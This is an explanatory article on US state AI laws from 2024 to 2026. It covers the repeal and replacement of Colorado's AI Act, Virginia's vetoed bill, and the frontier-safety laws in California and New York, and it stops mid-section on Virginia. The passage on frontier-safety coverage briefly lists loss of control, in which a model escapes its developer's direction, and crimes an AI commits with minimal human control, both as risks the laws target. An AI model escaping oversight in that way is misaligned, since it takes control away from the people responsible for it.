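# Algorithmic-Discrimination Laws and Frontier-Safety Laws in US States, 2024–2026

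## What are algorithmic-discrimination laws and frontier-safety laws?

Algorithmic-discrimination laws are meant to stop AI systems from disadvantaging people because of race, sex, disability or similar traits when a business decides whom to hire, lend to, insure or house. Frontier-safety laws require the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models to disclose how they guard against disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. US state legislators wrote both kinds of bill between 2024 and 2026. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier-safety laws, but most of the broad discrimination bills that reached a governor were vetoed, greatly weakened or repealed.

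In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to enact a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, the Colorado AI Act. Legislators later postponed its start date, and it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

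### Disparate impact and intent

US discrimination law has two main tests, and the dispute over the state bills was partly about which should apply to software. Under the intent test, discrimination is unlawful only if somebody meant to discriminate. Under the disparate-impact test, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it to.

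Suppose a company uses software to screen job applicants, and it passes 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 40 of 100 Black applicants (40%) on to an interview. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.67. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, applies the 1978 federal hiring guidelines to employers (EEOC, 2024). These guidelines contain a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software fails this test because 0.67 is below 0.8.

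Failing doesn't settle the matter, though. For one thing, the gap might be luck. Statisticians check this by dividing the difference in rates by the size of difference that chance alone would tend to produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the overall selection rate. In the example z is about 3.3, well above the usual cutoff of 1.96. With a tenth as many applicants (12 of 20 against 4 of 10), the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be about 1.0, too low to rule out chance. Under the guidelines, an employer may keep using a test with an adverse impact if it has validated the test, for instance by showing that scores predict job performance. If an equally valid test with less adverse impact is available, the employer should use that one.

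Under an intent standard, the same applicants would have a much harder time, because they would have to show that the company chose or tuned the software to keep Black applicants out. The numbers might help as circumstantial evidence, but they wouldn't be enough alone. Software can produce lopsided results that nobody intended, because it learns whatever patterns are in the data about past employees.

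*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games, processed for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes. But US guidelines call for assessing each job separately. By that measure, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A disparate-impact claim could at least start from these figures, but a claim that needed proof of intent would probably fail, because pymetrics was actively trying to remove bias from each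 of its models.

In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race in order to even out results. The opinion doesn't amend the federal employment statute or end private lawsuits or claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent a plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The choice of test in state law therefore matters more now than when the first bills appeared.

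### Whom each kind of law covers

Algorithmic-discrimination bills apply to AI systems based on the decisions they are used to make. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the original Colorado AI Act, defines algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system, so it covers both the treatment and impact tests. It defines a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets a job, a place in education, a loan or other financial service, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service, or on the cost or terms. An AI system that makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in making it, is a "high-risk" system. The label depends on how the system is used, so it can apply even to quite primitive software.

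Duties fall on both the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a résumé screener to a hospital that is hiring nurses, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built its own screener would be both. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, explain that legislators wanted separate duties because the developer knows how it trained the system but usually can't see what happens when the deployer uses it, while the deployer sees the results but may know nothing about the training.

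A frontier-safety law applies to an AI model and the company that develops it. The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the total number of arithmetic steps in training. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident of a listed kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds much the same list in all the state bills: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI commits with minimal human control. Most bills add loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's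 direction.

The two kinds of law therefore overlap very little. A bank that uses a small machine-learning model to reject loan applicants could have fallen under Colorado's original act, even though its model would fall far short of 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer can meet its catastrophic-risk duties under SB 53 without checking whether its model ranks job applicants by race. This separation was a choice rather than a technical necessity, since the European Union's rules for the largest models also cover risks such as rights violations, according to CSIS.

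### The working group and its template

The discrimination bills can be traced to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. In May 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told a reporter that he planned to bring together legislators from different states to work on AI, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. More than 60 joined at first. Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023) reported that by that October about 90 legislators and staff members from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks. A year later the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) counted over 200 legislators from more than 45 states. The Forum, a Washington think tank, organized the group's meetings but had given up that role by February 2025.

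Sources disagree about how far the group produced the bills. In Tech Policy Press' *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*, the Forum said that it drafted no bills and did not press legislators toward any particular approach. In an open letter, published by IAPP as *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the legislators warned of bias and inaccuracy but added that a model bill from some members did not imply endorsement by the others. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, however, traced Colorado's act directly to a multistate working group. The bills' wording supports Cato's account, since the phrase "substantial factor" first appeared in Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 in 2024 and Colorado's legislators adopted it the same year.

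Rice and colleagues describe a typical algorithmic-discrimination bill. It covers AI used in consequential decisions and either bans discriminatory systems or, as in Colorado, imposes a legal duty of reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable company would take. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. People affected by these decisions have a right to know that AI was involved, and often a right to correct wrong data and appeal. The state attorney general enforces the law.

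Much of this resembles European law. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) likened the Colorado bill to the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, because both take a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for more serious uses. Rice and colleagues found that nearly all the proposals also borrowed the idea of "legal or similarly significant" effects from EU data-protection law. But the American bills concentrate on areas that US civil-rights law already covers, which limits the resemblance.

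The hardest drafting problem was how much a machine must contribute before the law applies. A low threshold catches any system that "facilitates" a decision, and industry representatives objected that this could sweep in calculators and spreadsheets. A high threshold catches only a system that is the "controlling factor." Civil-rights groups replied that an employer could then escape by having a person rubber-stamp whatever the software recommends. They had some evidence for the worry. New York City already required audits of hiring software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, and Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers that turned up only 18 posted audit reports. (Some of the other employers may have had no covered software, so the figure can't tell us how many broke the law.)

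The "substantial factor" wording was the compromise, and neither side liked it. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* records that the template bills annoyed free-market groups because of the paperwork and consumer groups because of the exceptions for human review. In January 2025 EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, urged the working group to ban algorithmic discrimination outright and let individuals sue. Because its natural supporters wanted something else, the template was in a weak position before any governor saw it.

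### Catastrophic risk and the companies' own promises

The frontier bills started from a different concern, the extreme risks that frontier models might pose. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) identifies California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on those risks. Its supporters warned that AI could help spread weapons of mass destruction and dangerous hacking abilities. They also worried about losing control of AI, an unusual concern for a legislature because the harm would come from the system itself and not from a criminal using it.

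These bills also built on safety policies that leading AI companies already published under names such as "responsible scaling" or "preparedness." The policies set out levels of danger a model might reach and the precautions the company would take at each. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies signed voluntary commitments along these lines. Phillips-Robins and Singer observe that companies had followed the voluntary practice unevenly and that no law required them to publish anything. The later state bills made the practice compulsory. A developer must write and publish a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (SB 53 calls it a frontier AI framework), and several of the bills also require developers to report serious incidents to the state.

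For a company that already had such a policy, a frontier bill largely made existing work legally required, whereas most hospitals and landlords facing a discrimination bill had never written an impact assessment.

### Why states acted, and what a governor can do

Congress had passed no significant law on AI safety or transparency by late 2024, although as many as eight AI bills were before a Senate committee. At least 40 states had AI bills in the 2024 session by early June, according to a national count cited by the Cato Institute. SB 1047's supporters argued that California should act if Congress would not. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, legislators also hoped that a large state's rules would become the national standard in practice, since few companies want to build a separate product for each state. States also routinely handle consumer protection, and Colorado's legislators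 put their AI act inside the state's existing Consumer Protection Act. Opponents in Washington have tried to displace such laws through federal preemption, but so far Congress has not passed an act that does so.

Governors decided the fate of several of these bills. A veto blocks a bill unless the legislature overrides it. In states such as California and Virginia, an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely happens. Governors can also use a veto message to start work on another bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would work with AI researchers on a bill he could support.

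A governor can also sign a bill and criticize it in a signing statement. The statement has no force of law, but the governor can use it to tell legislators and lobbyists that the text is still open to change. In May 2024, Polis used one to express reservations about the Colorado AI Act and urge legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024).

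New York has a more binding device, the chapter amendment, named for the numbered chapter that each signed bill becomes in that year's laws. Bills often pass in June and wait months for a signature while the governor's staff negotiates changes with the sponsors. The governor then signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second law amending it. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to negotiate changes to the RAISE Act, New York's frontier-safety bill, so companies would have to obey a different text from the one that passed in June.

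The table lists the main bills that reached a governor.

| State and bill | Kind | Passed | Fate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | May 2024 | Signed, postponed, then repealed in May 2026 | Repealed; never took effect |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination, employment only | May 2024 | Signed August 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Frontier safety | August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Dead |
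| Virginia HB 2094 | Discrimination | February 2025 | Vetoed March 2025 | Dead |
| Texas HB 149 | Discrimination, intent standard | Spring 2025 | Cut down, then signed June 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier safety | June 2025 | Signed December 2025, subject to a chapter amendment | Enacted, in amended form |
| California SB 53 | Frontier safety | September 2025 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
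| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions, mainly disclosure and review | May 2026 | Signed May 2026; replaced SB 24-205 | Due to start January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier safety, with outside audits | By June 2026 | Enacted | Enacted |

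## What did the Colorado AI Act require, and why was it repealed before it took effect?

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) would have required companies to check their software for discrimination before anyone complained. Most discrimination law relies on people to complain after they lose a job or an apartment and suspect discrimination. The act's duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but in the two years after passing it, legislators dropped the preventive requirements and kept a set of rights for individuals.

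### Reasonable care

The act required reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty covered only the uses it intended and had agreed to in its contracts. Since only "unlawful" treatment or impact counted, a gap in outcomes between two groups would not by itself have been algorithmic discrimination.

Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the act created a rebuttable presumption to give companies more certainty. If a company met the act's requirements and any rules the attorney general added, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company could therefore cause discrimination without breaking the act if it had taken reasonable care. Skipping the required paperwork could break the act even if the company's system was fair.

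The act required deployers to have a risk-management program that named the people and procedures they used to find and reduce discrimination. Whether a program was good enough depended partly on the company's size and on outside standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency NIST. Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment when they began using a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Separately, they had to check each year that the system wasn't causing discrimination.

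### A landlord and a tenant score

Suppose a Denver landlord with 80 employees licenses a tenant-scoring tool from a software vendor. The tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on their credit history, income and past evictions. A leasing manager looks at the score and decides whether to accept the applicant. Dana applies, scores 48, and the manager turns her down.

The act would have covered the tool despite the manager's involvement. The Colorado General Assembly defined a "substantial factor" as an AI output that assists in a decision and could alter the outcome. Dana's score clearly meets that definition, and housing was on the list of consequential decisions. The vendor would have been the developer and the landlord the deployer.

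Before Dana applies, the vendor must give the landlord documents that describe the tool's proper and improper uses, summarize its training data, disclose its known limitations, and explain how the vendor tested for discrimination and what it did about any it found. The vendor must also give the landlord whatever the landlord needs for an impact assessment. On its website, the vendor must list the kinds of high-risk systems it sells and describe how it manages the risk of discrimination.

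The landlord then writes its own impact assessment, which covers how staff will monitor the tool, and posts a statement on its website about the systems it uses and how it manages their risks. Before the decision, it must tell Dana that it is using the tool, what the tool is for, and how to contact the company.

After rejecting Dana, the landlord must tell her the principal reasons, including how much the score contributed, what type of data went into it, and where the data came from. Dana may correct wrong data, such as an eviction record that belongs to someone else with the same name, and may appeal the decision. A person must review the appeal if technically feasible.

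Now suppose the landlord's annual review finds that the tool rejects far more Black applicants than white applicants with similar payment records, and the landlord concludes that the tool has caused unlawful discrimination. The landlord has 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the landlord also sends the vendor a credible report, the vendor has 90 days to tell the attorney general and every other landlord it knows is using the tool. This reporting requirement is probably the most useful part of the act, because one landlord's discovery would reach all the vendor's customers. It is also the part a company's lawyers would like least, because it requires the company to report itself.

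A landlord or other deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees would have been exempt from the risk-management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement, provided it used the tool as intended, didn't train it on its own data, and passed along the vendor's assessment. It would still have had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. But a landlord with 12 employees might never have found out that its tool was discriminating, because nothing would have required it to check.

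### Exemptions and penalties

The act treated insurers as compliant if they were already subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms. It treated banks as compliant if their regulators examined them under guidance that was at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for discrimination. The act didn't apply to systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, or to certain health-care recommendations that needed a provider to carry them out. Its definition of discrimination excluded testing a system for bias and using one to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

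Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Dana couldn't sue under it, though she kept whatever claims she had under existing civil-rights law. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. A landlord that failed to notify 300 applicants would in theory have risked $6 million. A company had a defense if it could prove that it had found and fixed the problem itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had otherwise followed a recognized risk-management framework.

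### A signature "with reservations"

The legislature passed the bill in four weeks, from its introduction on April 10, 2024, to the final vote on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill spent five days in the House. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* calls the 41–22 House vote largely partisan, although about six Democrats voted no. The Senate passed the final version 28–7.

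Business groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, asked Governor Polis to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis signed it on May 17, but in his signing statement he criticized its "complex compliance regime," as Seyfarth's *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024) records, and warned that a state-by-state patchwork could hold back innovation. He also asked Congress for a federal law to "limit and preempt" such burdens, including those in the law he was signing. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* singles out this request as perhaps the most remarkable passage in the statement.

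Polis also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent," according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. He said discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, which is an odd account of American law, since job and housing law had allowed disparate-impact claims for decades. But legislators learned from his objection that he doubted the act's legal test as well as its paperwork.

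In June 2024, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the act, and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored it, joined Polis in promising to revise it. They wanted it to cover fewer systems, to put the burden on developers instead of small companies that merely used AI inside ordinary business software, and to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. The argument over the act's replacement therefore began twenty months before the act was due to take effect, and companies could reasonably conclude that they wouldn't have to obey it as written.

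### The failed bill of spring 2025

A year before the legislature repealed the act, Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, another of its sponsors, brought a bill to amend it, SB 25-318, in the last days of the 2025 session. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers, which was the act's central duty.

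KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reports that technology companies still argued small businesses would struggle to disclose every use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and that industry, consumer advocates and legislators couldn't agree on the changes. Weiser criticized the bill too, calling it "inadequate" to fix the original act's "unintended and problematic consequences" and recommending a delay if legislators couldn't improve it in time (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025).

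At the May 5 hearing, Rodriguez introduced the bill at 11:23 a.m. and offered the committee an amendment to replace its text, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). At 12:15 p.m. he moved to kill it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) records that the committee agreed, 5–2. Both votes against killing the bill came from Republicans, Mark Baisley and Rod Pelton. The failure can't be attributed to one side, because Rodriguez gave up the bill when nobody with a stake in it was satisfied.

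The remaining option was to postpone the act. US Senator Michael Bennet, Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, and others asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, according to Kiowa County Press. The session ended without a delay, so the effective date remained February 2026.

### The August 2025 session and the liability dispute

Polis called a special session for August 2025, mainly about the state budget, and put the AI act on the agenda. By then the hardest question was who should be liable when an AI tool discriminates.

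The usual options are "joint and several" liability and liability by share. Suppose Dana sues and wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the landlord 30%. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the full amount from either of them. If she collects it from the landlord, the landlord must try to recover $70,000 from the vendor. Under liability by share, the landlord owes her $30,000 and the vendor owes her $70,000, so if the vendor is bankrupt, she doesn't get the $70,000.

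Joint and several liability is the best rule for Dana, but each company has reason to fear it. The vendor may have to pay because a landlord used the tool for something it was never built to do, and the landlord may have to pay for a flaw in a model it can't inspect. Making one company bear all the liability is no easier to agree on, because developers and deployers are both well organized and any liability one avoids falls on the other.

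Rodriguez's bill for the special session, SB25B-004, originally took the joint approach. A competing House bill relied more on existing discrimination and consumer-protection law. Negotiators reached a tentative compromise, but it collapsed over liability, and Rodriguez reduced his bill to a change of date. The final bill moved the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026 and left the rest of the act largely intact, according to a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

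### The 2026 deal

A working group took up the problem again in 2026. Rodriguez brought more of the interested parties into the talks, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The resulting bill, SB 26-189, was introduced on May 1 and passed on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Its named supporters included Baisley and Pelton, the two Republicans who had voted to keep the 2025 bill alive.

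The deadline must have helped, because without a new law or another delay, a statute that its sponsor and enforcer had criticized for two years would have taken effect on June 30. The AI company xAI had also sued in federal court, and the Justice Department had moved to intervene. Weiser confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the old act over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

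Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), if somebody brings a discrimination claim under existing state law over a decision that software influenced, the court divides liability between the developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. A developer is liable only when the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for, which protects a vendor if a landlord misuses its product.

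Deployers gained a ban on certain contract terms. A large vendor can often require its customers to indemnify it, meaning that they agree to cover its legal losses. The new act voids such a clause where it would protect a company from paying for its own part in discrimination. In Dana's case, the vendor couldn't use such a clause to shift its $70,000 onto the landlord. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of this provision.

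### The old and new acts compared

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that assists in a consequential decision and could alter the outcome | Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None |
| Risk-management program and impact assessment | Yes, for most deployers | None |
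| Developer's documents | Uses, data, limitations, testing for discrimination and steps to reduce it | Uses, data categories, limitations, instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice before a decision | Normally direct to the person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, role of the AI, data types and sources | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the technology's role; more on request |
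| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to override |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Deployers with under 50 employees | Partly exempt | No general exemption |
| Correcting violations | A defense for companies that find and fix their own | Usually 60 days to fix after a notice, until 2030 |
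| Developer and deployer liability | No special rule | By relative fault; some indemnity clauses void |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

The new act covers much the same decisions as the old one, but it no longer covers legal services, and it covers employment decisions only where there is an actual or possible employer-employee relationship. It also makes more allowances for particular industries. Health-care organizations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt from most of it. Schools can use their existing student-records procedures, and lenders can use the notice that federal credit law already requires for rejected borrowers, as long as it includes the information the Colorado act requires. Holland & Knight describes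 such protections as "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 act.

Much of Dana's experience would stay the same. The vendor still gives the landlord documents about the tool. The landlord can satisfy the first notice requirement with a conspicuous link on its application page. After rejecting her, it must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what part the tool played and how she can learn more. If she asks, she gets the tool's name and developer and the types and sources of the data, to the extent the vendor has supplied this information. She can still correct the false eviction record and ask for a human review.

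The review itself might well be better under the new act, which requires a reviewer with training and authority who considers the relevant evidence and doesn't simply default to the software's output. The old act didn't define human review, so a manager who glanced at the score and confirmed it might have qualified. But the landlord now only has to offer review where it is "commercially reasonable," which is an easier excuse than technical impossibility. Dana also no longer has a right to the principal reasons for her rejection, only to a description of the decision and the software's role in it.

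The larger change is that the new act doesn't require the landlord or vendor to check whether the tool rejects too many Black applicants. If the landlord does check and finds a problem, it doesn't have to tell the attorney general. The vendor must disclose known limitations and notify its customers when those limitations change, so customers would still learn of some problems, but only once the vendor knew about them.

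### The attorney general's draft rules

The act required the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, the day the new duties begin. It appropriated $46,190 to his department for the first fiscal year, on the assumption that the work would take two-fifths of one additional employee's time.

The department published an interim draft on October 6, 2026 and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. The sharpest objections concern the phrase "materially influence," which determines whether the act applies. Under the draft, the state would presume that a score influenced a decision if the score was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and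 the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that its staff had independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, and the argument has some force. If the tool and a leasing manager each judged applicants correctly 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they'd agree on 82% of applicants (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the manager never looked at a score. But the draft applies the presumption only where the manager did look. The landlord also has the evidence about how its staff decided, and without the presumption the attorney general would have to prove what the manager was thinking. The law would cover very little if a landlord could avoid it just by having an employee say she'd have made the same decision anyway, so a rebuttable presumption seems fair.

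The Chamber's case on human review is weaker because the statute requires more than Crenshaw says. He calls the draft more prescriptive than the statute, which he describes as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The statute also requires the reviewer to consider relevant evidence, avoid defaulting to the output, and have enough information to understand what produced it.

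The Chamber also opposes the draft's requirement that deployers name their data sources, including particular data brokers, courts and former employers. It wants categories such as "public records" to be enough, because tracing every source through several vendors may be impossible. Tracing them would be a real burden for a company that makes thousands of decisions a week. But "public records" is nearly useless to Dana, who needs to know which database has somebody else's eviction under her name. The Chamber objects to releasing the score as well, because applicants or fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model operates.

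Finally, businesses wanted more time to comply. The department kept the January 1 date but said it would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw replied that this promise wasn't binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines.

EPIC, the privacy group, lobbied on the other side with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC called the draft a positive step but warned that deployers could still use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. The arguments of 2024 thus continued over the wording of the rules, where a phrase like "consistent with the outcome" may determine how many landlords have to send Dana a letter.

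### Refinement or gutting?

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises businesses, calls the new act "a more streamlined framework." Rodriguez presented it as a better balance and said at the signing that the effort "was always about not hurting AI," according to CBS News. On this reading, Colorado kept what matters to the people affected, notice that software was involved and access to human review, and cut documents that few people would have read.

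EPIC interprets the change differently in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It notes that the legislature removed the duty of care, risk-management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It describes the remaining rights as limited and points out that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt.

EPIC is closer to the truth about discrimination. A disparate impact is a pattern across many applicants, so Dana can't see it in her own rejection letter. She might learn that her score was 48 and that her eviction record was wrong, but not that Black applicants with clean records score ten points lower on average. Somebody has to collect the results and compare the groups to find that out, and the new act doesn't require anyone to do so. The right to correct data doesn't help when the data is accurate but the model uses it unfairly.

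The case for refinement is stronger if you doubt that the old duties would have worked. A landlord could have commissioned a bland assessment, filed it, and gained a legal presumption that it had been careful. The act never took effect, so there is no evidence about how good the assessments would have been or how often companies would have reported themselves. The small-business complaint was also reasonable, even with the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees. A landlord with 80 employees probably has no one who knows how to test a statistical model.

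It is harder to explain why the vendor's duties were removed too. The vendor built the model, has the technical staff, and could test it once for all its customers. In June 2024 Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez said they wanted to concentrate regulation on developers. Keeping the duty of care for developers alone would have fitted that aim, but the 2026 act dropped it for everyone.

The new liability rule might partly replace it. The act confirms that both developers and deployers may be liable under state anti-discrimination law, and a vendor that can't shift its share of the damages onto customers has a financial reason to test its product. But the strength of that incentive depends on the threat of a lawsuit, and an applicant who wants to sue will usually need evidence of a pattern, which the new act doesn't require anyone to collect.

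## Why was Virginia's bill vetoed and Texas's cut down?

In February 2025, while Colorado's legislators were still trying to repair their act, Virginia's legislature passed a narrower version of it. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill in March. Texas legislators started with a bill much like Colorado's, removed nearly all its duties, and passed the rest by large margins.

### Virginia's narrower bill

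Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer, sponsored Virginia's HB 2094. The state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science backed the effort, according to Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025). The bill, which took its basic structure from Colorado, would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination from July 1, 2026, including unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment.

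Virginia's bill differed from Colorado's act mainly in how much the software had to contribute to a decision. Colorado's act covered software that assisted a decision and could alter the outcome. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) would have covered such software only if its output was also the "principal basis" for the decision. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes the same difference in *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law*.

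The definition of "principal basis" is badly drafted. It means using an output without human review or involvement "or" meaningful consideration by a human, which leaves unclear whether one of these must be missing or both. If both had to be missing, an employer could have avoided the law by having a recruiter click "approve" on every recommendation. If one was enough, clicking without meaningful consideration would not have exempted the employer.

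The bill also excluded software that performed a "narrow procedural task" or only prepared for an assessment. It exempted 19 technologies, including spreadsheets, self-driving cars, and chatbots whose usage policy forbids discriminatory content.

Virginia's definition of a consequential decision was narrower than Colorado's. It left out essential government services, and it covered only whether a service or opportunity was granted or denied, not its cost or terms. A lender's software that approved Black borrowers at higher interest rates would have fallen outside the definition. The bill added parole, probation and marital status, but it excluded government bodies from its definition of a deployer, so a parole board that used a risk score would have had no duties under the bill.

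Deployers would have needed a risk-management program and an impact assessment before first using a system and before any significant update but, unlike in Colorado, not every year. They wouldn't have had to report discrimination to the attorney general. A rejected person could have gotten reasons, corrected data and appealed only if the decision used personal data beyond what she had supplied.

The bill gave companies several safe harbors. Courts would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it met the bill's requirements, and that a system met those requirements if it followed NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework. The bill exempted insurers under state supervision and many health-care uses, and it treated banks as compliant if their regulators had guidance on high-risk AI. But it had no general exemption for small companies.

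Only the attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful, plus legal costs. If a company failed to notify 300 applicants and a court counted each applicant separately, the maximum at the ordinary rate would be $300,000, compared with $6 million in Colorado. The attorney general could also give a company 45 days to fix a violation.

### The case for and against HB 2094

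The bill passed the House 51–47 on February 4 and the Senate 21–19 on February 19, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). The next day the House accepted the Senate's version, 52–46. All three votes fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Supporters said the bill was necessary to prevent bias and ensure fairness, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*. In *Victory in Virginia*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, praised a clause that addressed complaints about paperwork by letting companies reuse an assessment they had written for an equivalent law elsewhere.

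The R Street Institute (2025), which opposed Virginia's bill, told Governor Youngkin that existing civil-rights and consumer-protection laws could deal with algorithmic discrimination, and it compared the bill to European regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), another opponent, complained that nobody had properly analyzed how the liability and assessment rules would affect smaller businesses.

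Others did offer numbers, but I wouldn't put much weight on them.

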